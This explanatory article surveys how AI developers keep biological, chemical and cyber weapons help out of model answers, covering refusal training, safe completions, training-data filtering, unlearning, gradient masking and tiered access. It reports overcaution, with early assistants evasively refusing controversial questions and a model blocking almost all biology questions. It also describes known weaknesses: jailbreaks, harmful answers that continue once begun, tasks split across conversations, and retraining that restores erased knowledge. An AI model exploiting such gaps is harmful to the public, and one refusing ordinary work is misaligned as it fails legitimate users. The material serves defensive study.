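# Keeping dangerous technical knowledge out of AI answers: refusal training, classifier filters, tiered access and their known weaknesses

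## What knowledge is being held back, and why is it hard to separate from ordinary science?

General-purpose AI models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini answer questions on almost any subject, including some where a good answer could help a person do great harm. Their developers try to withhold a small part of what the models can produce, chiefly help with biological and chemical weapons and with cyberattacks. A safeguard is any measure, inside the model or around it, that keeps the model from giving such help. Dangerous requests are hard to separate from legitimate ones because doctors, vaccine researchers and network defenders need much of the same material and ask for it in much the same words.

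*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several major developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The tests had not shown that the models would do so.

### How a model comes to know these things

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that together turn an input text into an output text. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of development, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Much of the text comes from the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025)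 notes that this text includes scientific papers, books and online discussions, so a model trained on it learns virology and genetic engineering along with everything else.

Knowledge acquired this way is not stored in a file that an engineer could delete, and it can extend beyond what any one document contained. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium of AI developers, warns that a model may combine pieces of information that are harmless separately, such as general chemistry and unrelated methods of optimisation, in ways that let it assist with something dangerous. A developer who removed every openly hazardous document therefore still could not be sure that the model was unable to help. However, as *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) observes, a model cannot produce information that was absent from pre-training unless later training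 or the user's prompt supplies it. How well removal works thus depends on how much of the neighbouring science is removed too.

Models have absorbed a considerable amount of this knowledge. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised questions on diagnosing faults in laboratory procedures, the leading model scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists answering within their own areas of expertise scored 22.1 per cent. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), who report these figures in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, add that such a score does not establish that anyone could carry out an experiment from start to finish.

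### Why biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. Most of these frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber capabilities, and AI systems acting autonomously. The first two concern what people might do with a model's help, and among the weapons, biology gets the most attention. Anthropic gives two reasons for this. First, an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, which most weapons cannot do. Second, cheaper DNA synthesis and more standardised laboratory kits have weakened some of the material obstacles that happened to protect the public, which makes know-how more important.

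This argument is about severity, and Anthropic itself places the danger among low-probability, high-impact scenarios. Bengio and colleagues report that other experts think a novice would still face serious challenges in acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. Chemical weapons raise similar questions, but evaluators have studied them less.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, the harm is already happening. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the effort in an intrusion. A model's answer can also lead to damage in far fewer steps, because malicious code can be the weapon itself, whereas a biological weapon must be physically made and an answer is at most one ingredient.

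### Why the topic does not reveal the purpose

Dual-use knowledge is knowledge that serves both legitimate work and serious harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to protect against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A rule against helping people grow pathogens or isolate toxins would have covered an essential step in both projects.

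The same overlap exists in software security. Defenders and attackers both search programs for flaws, defenders to repair them and attackers to break in. Their work is the same until they find a flaw, so a model that helps one can help the other. Attackers also sometimes work out how to exploit a flaw from the published patch. According to Anthropic's account of its cyber safeguards, legitimate and harmful work differ in context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A model usually has only the text of a request to go on, and anyone can type that they are a vaccine researcher or that a network's owner has hired them to test it.

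Developers therefore judge which dual-use help matters by its uplift, which is the help a model gives a person beyond what other available sources would give. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. If a model could have found it in December of that year, when no other tool could, the uplift to an attacker would have been large. A model that finds the same flaw today provides no uplift, because every scanner detects it. Anthropic accordingly tries to block its most capable models from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, rather than blocking all searches for flaws.

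Researchers in biology usually compare what people can do with an AI model to what they can do with only an internet connection. The difference is hard to measure because a realistic trial of weapons development could breach national security law or the treaties that ban such weapons, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks that require similar skills. Their results range from no detectable gain to large gains, depending on the task and the model.

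A safeguard working under these conditions will block some harmless requests (false positives) and let some harmful ones through (false negatives). Where the two kinds of request look alike, a stricter setting reduces false negatives but increases false positives, so the developer has to decide which are worse. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, it chose to block almost all biology questions because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, knowing that legitimate users would be refused too.

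A third problem is that some people try to cause false negatives. They do this with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to answer what its safeguards should block. Unlike ordinary errors, jailbreaks are deliberately sought, and how hard people can search for them depends on who they are.

### Whom a safeguard has to stop

The least equipped adversary is a novice working alone. A model can give a novice information and help with troubleshooting, but laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words, and the novice still lacks much of it. Chan and colleagues point out that a person with some university training in biology may gain more than the novice, because they can ask more precise questions and are better at recognising a poor answer. Organised groups can pool the skills and equipment needed to act on information. State programmes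 are already highly capable, so their relative gain is small, but even a modest improvement may matter more in absolute terms because they have specialist staff, proprietary data and advanced laboratories. Chan and colleagues also single out insiders, who already hold the credentials that a developer would check.

Developers at first worried mostly about novices. In 2025, Anthropic's reasoning focused on people with basic scientific training. By August 2026 Anthropic was also citing a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, which access to a frontier model could accelerate. In cybersecurity the motive can be money, and SecurityWeek reported in June 2026 that Anthropic expected people who could profit from attacks to try to get round its protections. People still disagree about whether AI mainly opens the field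 to novices or mainly makes existing experts more efficient.

A measure that stops a novice may do little against anyone else, so a claim that a safeguard works is incomplete unless it specifies the adversary. Novices do not know which part of a task is difficult, so they tend to ask for all of it in plain terms, which makes their requests the easiest to recognise. A skilled person may need help with only one step, and that step may be indistinguishable from ordinary research. A well-funded group has time to search for jailbreaks and can recruit people who are good at it. One person seldom needs both skill with language models and expertise in a dangerous field if the group can hire for each. Anthropic's draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks scores the two separately. The group can also leave the developer's service and retrain an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

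### Four layers, and what stacking them achieves

Developers rely on four main layers of protection:

- Refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline or limit certain answers.
- Leaving knowledge out of the model, by removing hazardous material from the training text or trying to erase what the model has learned from it.
- Classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that judge whether a request or an answer falls in a blocked category.
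- Tiered access, under which the developer offers one model in several versions and loosens some safeguards only for users it has vetted.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers much the same set. It adds the evaluations that developers run before release, which help them decide whether to release a model and on what terms.

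No layer is good enough alone, and pushing any one to its limit has serious drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum judges, for example, that removing all dual-use science from the training text would severely degrade the model for legitimate scientific, medical and security work. Several moderate measures may hinder users less than one extreme measure. This is the reasoning behind defence in depth, the practice of arranging independent protections so that if one fails another still holds. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) traces the idea to nuclear reactor safety and computer security, and notes a related idea in aviation, the "Swiss cheese model". Each protection is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

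Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the risk that they all fail is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the risk is 0.1, ten times that of the single technique.

Real safeguards lie somewhere in between. With two layers, the combined failure rate is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has. Suppose each fails against one attack in ten, but half of the attacks that beat the first also beat the second. The combined failure rate is then 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the layers were independent. If one attack in a hundred exploits a weakness common to all ten layers, adding more layers with the same weakness cannot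 bring the total risk below one in a hundred, which is a hundred million times the rate for ten independent layers.

These safeguards probably share weaknesses. Refusal training and classifiers both depend on judging a text, so a dangerous task that looks like routine research may pass both. Tiered access can add another shared weakness if it loosens both refusals and classifiers for vetted users, because one misused account then defeats both layers. The classifier and the model it guards may also make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software that AI systems write, defend and test, cites evidence that the errors of different models become more correlated as the models become more capable. Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for aligning AI systems against seven ways of failing and tentatively found much overlap. Neither work measured safeguards against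 weapons or cyber misuse, so the size of the problem in this field remains unknown.

Multiplying failure rates also gives only the chance that a single random attempt succeeds, and a determined person tries again. If the combined safeguards stop 999 in 1,000 attempts, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, unless the developer notices and closes the account. Making that many attempts costs a funded group very little.

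A developer therefore gains most from layers that fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a technique with distinct failures over a more reliable one that shares the failures of the rest. For example, leaving knowledge out of a model does not require guessing a user's purpose, and an identity check depends on who the user is, not how the request is worded. Bengio and colleagues extend the principle beyond AI to controls on the reagents and other materials that a biological attack would need, which a cleverly worded prompt cannot bypass.

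## How is a model trained to refuse, and why is that not enough?

Refusal training is part of post-training, the stage after pre-training in which a model that only continues text becomes an assistant that follows instructions. A newly pre-trained model has broad knowledge and no rule for withholding any of it. The developer has to supply that rule and train the model to apply it to millions of requests that nobody wrote down in advance.

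### From a written policy to a trained model

Refusal training starts with a written policy that sets out which answers the developer allows in each category of risk. OpenAI's older policy on wrongdoing required the model to refuse any request for advice or instructions for a harmful act. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the policy that replaced it, which is based instead on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. Step-by-step procedures and troubleshooting can do this, while a high-level summary usually doesn't.

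Next, the developer turns the policy into example conversations, each pairing a request with the answer the policy calls for. AI models now write many of these examples. In *STAR-1* (2025), an openly published recipe, researchers wrote policies for eight categories of harm, had one model sort requests into the categories, and had a second model answer about 41,000 requests with the matching policy in view. They kept 1,000 of the results for training. Developers also include helpful answers to harmless requests, because a model trained only on refusals would refuse far too much.

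In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate these examples. As in pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights, this time to raise the probability the model gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the approved answer. In this stage, the model gets no feedback on answers it writes itself.

Models are trained to refuse through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a set of requests, a second AI system called a reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that score highly. In the standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. This typically takes tens of thousands of human judgements.

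Rewarding harmlessness alone would favour a model that refused everything. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a milder form of this problem in Anthropic's early assistants. Because the people rating their answers had rewarded evasion, the assistants often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request they could go on giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Developers therefore score helpfulness as well as safety, and much of the later work concerns how to combine the two.

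### Three published variants

Constitutional AI replaces people's judgements about harm with those of a model guided by a short list of written principles. Bai and colleagues began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers. They had the model criticise each answer against a randomly chosen principle, rewrite it, and repeat the cycle with other principles. Fine-tuning on the final rewrites produced a first, safer model.

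In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers combined these choices with human judgements of helpfulness to train the reward model. Crowdworkers who compared the finished models found them less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. The new models also tended to explain their objections instead of dodging the question. (Anthropic later used written constitutions to train classifiers too.)

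The principles in Constitutional AI only help to produce training data, so the model has to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's researchers give such a model a request and the relevant policy, and record its reasoning and answer. They filter the results, delete the policy from the record and fine-tune the model on what remains. Because the recorded reasoning cites and applies the policy, the model learns both what the rules are and how to use them. The researchers then train the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the policy.

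OpenAI reported that o1, trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than the earlier GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. A stricter refusal threshold alone could not have improved both.

A model can learn to reason about safety and still give some unsafe answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) found this in small open models of up to 14 billion parameters that were taught by reasoning models. Internally, the unsafe answers resembled the output of the student model before safety training. When the researchers drew eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try produced a safe one more than half the time. Successful attacks fell by 28 to 35 per cent on three benchmarks when the researchers chose the answer that least resembled the original model's output. A frontier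 model that learns from its own reasoning may do better than these students, so the effect may differ in size.

OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, builds on deliberative alignment but changes what the reward model scores. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the reason for this change with two prompts requesting the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics. o3, a refusal-trained model, answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded more suspicious. Its response depended on the intent it inferred, although the information would have been equally useful to a malicious user in both cases.

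A model trained for safe completions learns to answer directly, answer in general terms without operational detail, or decline with a reason and safer alternatives. It declines when the user states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information itself would otherwise be allowed.

During reinforcement learning, each answer receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

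*r* = *h* × *s*

The helpfulness score also includes credit for indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a useful alternative. In an invented example, a request touches on a restricted procedure. Complete instructions might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, which earns nothing. A bare refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 earns 0.1, and a general explanation with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 earns 0.6. If OpenAI had added the scores instead of multiplying them, the dangerous instructions would have earned 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

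Multiplying the scores gives a severe violation no reward, but a mild one can still be rewarded. An answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.7 earns 0.63, slightly more than the fully safe explanation. How often that happens depends on how much the reward model deducts for mild violations.

### One question, two kinds of answer

A student might ask why making a live vaccine requires growing the virus. The question is harmless, but it contains words that also appear in dangerous requests.

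A model that has learned to refuse anything close to growing pathogens will also refuse a student's introductory question about the subject. This makes nobody safer, because the explanation is in any introductory textbook. The student learns nothing and may also conclude that the subject itself is forbidden.

A safe completion explains that a live vaccine contains a weakened form of the virus, which multiplies a little in the body so that the immune system learns to recognise the real one. Viruses can reproduce only inside living cells, so manufacturers have to grow the weakened virus in cells to make enough vaccine. The answer might add that some other vaccines, such as messenger RNA vaccines, do not need this step. It does not include a laboratory procedure, which the student did not ask for.

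Under OpenAI's scheme, this question should get a direct answer. If the model wrongly treats it as sensitive and answers only in general terms, the student still gets nearly everything they wanted, whereas a model that can only comply or refuse would give them no answer if it made the same mistake. If the student then asked for a detailed protocol for growing a dangerous virus, a model following OpenAI's scheme could keep explaining the principle, withhold the protocol and refer the student to the course's teaching staff.

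### How safe completions compare with refusals

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The first pair had the same architecture, data and amount of safety training, and differed only in whether that training used refusals or safe completions. The second pair was two released products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in many other ways, including general capability. Although the second comparison shows what users received, the first is better evidence about the training method.

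The test set held about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, more than half of them about illicit activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. Another AI model graded the answers for safety and rated the safe ones for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. In the matched pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones.

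External reviewers then judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. Three to five people assessed each comparison.

| Reviewers' judgement | Refusal training | Safe completion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Matched pair: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Matched pair: answer judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
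| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answer judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The helpfulness figures do not add up to 100 per cent because reviewers could declare a tie.

On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risk, safe completion raised helpfulness in the matched pair by about half a point with no loss of safety. In the released products, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

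These results make a good case for safe completions in ordinary use. However, the large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts should be interpreted cautiously, because the scale always gives a bare refusal the lowest mark, so any polite explanation counts as an improvement. The matched safe-completion model also did slightly worse on safety for malicious prompts about illicit activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor. Finally, the prompts came from everyday traffic, where few users have the time and skill to search for a jailbreak.

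OpenAI has kept the approach, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the rate of safe completion as its main measure of how the model handles difficult requests. Other researchers are working in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but adjusts the model's internal activity while it answers so that a refusal includes an explanation and constructive alternatives.

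### The problem of the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training had mostly changed how answers began. They tested versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma on 330 harmful instructions. The safety-trained Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time.

Those few words prevented many harmful answers even without safety training. The version of Llama without that training gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions. When the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase, this fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the phrase. In ordinary writing, a refusal usually continues as a refusal, and the model had already learned that pattern in pre-training.

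Qi and colleagues also compared the models with and without safety training at each position in a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities *P* departs from another set *Q*:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

Here *x* ranges over the possible next tokens, and the divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer had begun, the trained model continued it much as the untrained one would have, which helped explain several kinds of jailbreak.

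The cause lay in the training data. People who write example refusals do not normally begin with half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the later part of a harmful answer, so training does not penalize what it would write there. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds the more general reason that language models tend to continue in a way consistent with the text so far.

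Qi and colleagues proposed training on answers that start badly and then turn into refusals. This helped, but Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that it mainly moved the weak point further into the answer. Their remedy prompts the model to reconsider at regular intervals by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, hidden from the user. Models had learned to decide at that marker whether to refuse, and inserting it again often made them stop. A version that reads the model's internal activity at the marker stopped nearly all harmful answers at every length tested, with few false positives on the benign tests. It also cut the average success rate of several well-known automated jailbreak methods from more than half to below 3 per cent. The check runs while the model is answering, so it protects a model only if the operator uses it.

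Other work changes the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the material in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly overall as standard training did, including well past the opening of the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request before it commits to an answer, which spreads the effect of safety training across the assessment. Outside training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 no longer lets software developers write the beginning of the model's answer, according to Laravel News.

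According to *First Token Matters* (2026), reasoning models tend to begin their reasoning with a word such as "Okay" whether or not they go on to refuse, so the first word no longer determines the outcome. Longer reasoning does not guarantee a safe decision either. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites evidence that many poorly aligned reasoning models recognised a harmful request and leaned towards refusal for most of their reasoning, then lost much of that tendency just before they began to answer.

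### What trained refusal cannot do

Refusal training leaves hazardous knowledge in the model's weights, even when it works well. The Frontier Model Forum notes that current methods change surface behaviour but not the underlying capabilities, and that retraining on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the change. Each refusal therefore depends on the model making the right decision that time. In a recent example, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's model without its usual surrounding safeguards. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its answers.

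Training also covers only a sample of possible requests, so a model has to generalise from its examples, and it may rely on a narrower feature of them than the developer intended. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that in some model families, refusal depends on a small internal signal of harm and makes little use of the model's wider representation of right and wrong. A dangerous request that produces only a weak signal could therefore get an answer, even if the model holds other information that counts against it.

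Developers try to fill the gaps with adversarial training, in which they generate attacks and train the model to resist them. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) judged the method useful but imperfect, because attackers regularly found new approaches that worked. A fair test therefore needs attacks that were not used in training. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that had produced none of the training data. It also ran longer tests in which an attacker could adapt to the model's answers, and counted a defence as successful only if the model avoided unsafe help on every attempt. Astra did better than its predecessors on both kinds of test, which suggests that it learned something more general than how to resist known attacks.

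Such tests do not measure the error rate in normal use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, estimates that 8.6 per 100,000 of the model's turns in ordinary conversations would violate the company's harassment policy. Most users in those conversations are not trying to get around the model's refusals, so a low rate is weak evidence of how well the model would resist someone who is.

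More training does not let a model identify who is asking, and the model usually sees only one conversation at a time. If someone splits a project across several conversations, each part may look like ordinary coursework, and the model can judge every part correctly and still provide harmful help overall. Better reasoning does not solve this problem, and it can make a model more responsive to a false story. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS could change a refusal into an answer, or an answer into a refusal, when the conversation contained arguments for doing so. This is reasonable if the arguments are true, but the model cannot verify them.

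OpenAI now uses systems outside the model to supply some of the missing context. With GPT-5.6, it used automated systems to look for unsafe patterns across conversations. It then trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The model relies on other systems to identify those users.

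## Can the knowledge be left out of the model?

Refusal training leaves hazardous knowledge in the weights, so some developers try to keep it out of the model. They can filter it from the training text, try to erase it from a finished model, or train the model so that the knowledge gathers in parts of the network they can later delete.

### Filtering the training text

A filter scores every document in the training collection for hazardous content, and the developer drops those that score above a threshold. A collection can hold hundreds of millions of documents, so developers mostly rely on keyword lists and small classifiers, which need little compute.

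For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions, using 550 billion tokens for each. The filter started from a list of terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. It kept every training document that contained fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90 per cent of them. The strict version of the filter removed all the rest, 8.42 per cent of documents in the main phase of pre-training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final phase and restored nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

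The researchers then tested the models on questions about biology that could bear on weapons. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. When they could compare the options side by side, filtering still lowered their scores, but by less than the best methods applied after training did. Filtering caused no overall loss on 53 academic subjects outside biology, or on tests of common sense and reading.

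Filtering had its clearest advantage over other safeguards when O'Brien and colleagues tried to put the knowledge back. They trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, and the models still resisted relearning it. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and each run took only about 17 hours on two chips. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power, because the harmless research dataset they used, together with its companion datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

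Anthropic ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of scoring documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model working from written rules, was the most accurate on artificial test documents but too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the researchers used a much smaller fine-tuned classifier. When they added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions, possibly because real training documents differ from the artificial ones.

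With the small classifier alone, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Scores on general knowledge, natural science, code, prose and mathematics did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as "medium" in size, do not give the share of documents removed, and left retraining to future work. Their unfiltered model also had little dangerous knowledge, so the experiment is better evidence on whether filtering preserves useful knowledge than on how far it could limit a frontier model.

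Dropping whole documents is wasteful when only a sentence or two is hazardous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related field. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Both methods had a stronger effect on larger models. But when the researchers deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective.

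### Erasing knowledge after training

Filtering requires a developer to decide what to remove before an expensive training run. Unlearning changes the weights of a finished model to make it perform badly on hazardous text and as well as before on everything else. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the model's error on the hazardous text. This tends to damage other abilities too.

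A widely used alternative is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It works on the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. In simplified form, RMU minimises

*L* = ‖*h*(*f*) − *c·u*‖² + *α* ‖*h*(*r*) − *h*₀(*r*)‖²

Here *f* is hazardous text to forget and *r* is ordinary text to retain. The activations of the model being modified are *h*, and those of the original model are *h*₀. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a random direction *u*, scaled by *c*, so that later layers can make little use of them. The second term, weighted by *α*, keeps the activations for ordinary text close to the original.

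The 2024 paper that introduced RMU also introduced a way to measure the result, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Specialists wrote its multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge close to what a weapons project would need but not dangerous in itself. One concerns the viral vectors that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Successful unlearning should lower the score towards 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among four options, without changing scores on general tests.

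A model's score on a multiple-choice test can overstate or understate what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the biology questions, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. More seriously, a model may fail the test while most of the knowledge remains in its weights. Unlearning alters a network that has already learned the subject, and the same weights also support general abilities, which limits how much unlearning can change them.

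Researchers later retrained the models to see how quickly the knowledge returned. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, and its score on the biology questions fell from 83.2 to 44.1 per cent. After 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning, the kind of training that users of open-weight models do routinely, the score was back at 78.3 per cent. Earlier researchers had found that even fine-tuning on unrelated text could restore erased knowledge. A company adapting such a model to its own work might therefore undo the safeguard without meaning to.

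### Gathering the knowledge where it can be deleted

Filters and unlearning both work best when someone has correctly identified the hazardous text, but in a large collection some of it is always missed. Gradient routing, introduced in 2024, is meant to tolerate such mistakes. Each training example normally produces a gradient, which is the change to every weight that would reduce the model's error. Gradient routing restricts which weights a given kind of text can change. If hazardous text changes only a small reserved part of the network, the developer can delete that part afterwards.

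Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant at Anthropic called selective gradient masking. In each layer block they reserved a small number of units for the unwanted subject, and then treated the training text in three ways:

- For text labelled as hazardous, the whole network makes the prediction, but the algorithm sets the gradients of all unreserved weights to zero, so only the reserved weights learn.
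- For text labelled as harmless, the algorithm switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
- For text without a confident label, training proceeds normally.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The original version of gradient routing blocked the learning signal at a different point, which disturbed the rest of the network more and let some hazardous information into the remaining weights.

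The method tolerates labelling mistakes because, once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled hazardous text mostly changes them too, even though nothing forces it to. The researchers measured this in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, about 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. This proportion was smaller in larger models, although the largest tested had only 64 million parameters.

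In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and compared ways of removing its knowledge of biology. A loose filter dropped only the biology articles, while a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking removed more biology than either filter and kept some of the neighbouring knowledge that the strict filter lost, but it made training on general knowledge about 5 or 6 per cent less efficient.

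The same idea can produce several versions of one model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a separate small module for each of four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language). An operator can switch each module on or off, so a developer could offer different versions to different users. In models of 800 million parameters, the results came close to those of five separately filtered models, with about a fifth of the computation for training. The method also coped better with poor labelling. When half the labels were missing, a model with the modules off performed on the removed subjects like an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training. A filtered model performed like one 85 per cent of the way through, so filtering had barely held it back. The method's results stayed close to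 those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

All these methods require training from scratch. Jin and colleagues applied the idea to existing models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. They copied the experts that the router used most heavily for hazardous text relative to ordinary text. Further training concentrated the hazardous knowledge in the copies and let it fade from the originals. To produce the public version, they removed the copies and applied a light round of RMU.

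This model's score on the biology questions rose only from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent after the same 250 million tokens of fine-tuning that had largely undone RMU. In the procedure that Jin and colleagues describe, however, the developer does this fine-tuning with the extra experts attached and removes them at the end. The result is therefore good evidence that a developer can keep improving a model without bringing the knowledge back, but weaker evidence about what happens when someone downloads the public version and retrains it.

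### How much retraining do these methods withstand?

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether filtering could be made harder to undo. They filtered medical documents out of the training text and set aside some of the most strongly medical ones. After every 50 steps of normal training, they took one step of gradient ascent on these documents, which pushed the model away from medicine while it learned everything else.

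The table compares their results with those of Shilov and colleagues. It shows how many tokens about the removed subject each model had to be retrained on before it could predict text on that subject as well as a model trained on everything.

| Method | Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million parameters | Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million | 0.15 million (after filtering) |
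| Filtering documents | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | not tested | 0.23 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | not tested |
| Filtering plus suppression during training | not tested | 2.09 million |

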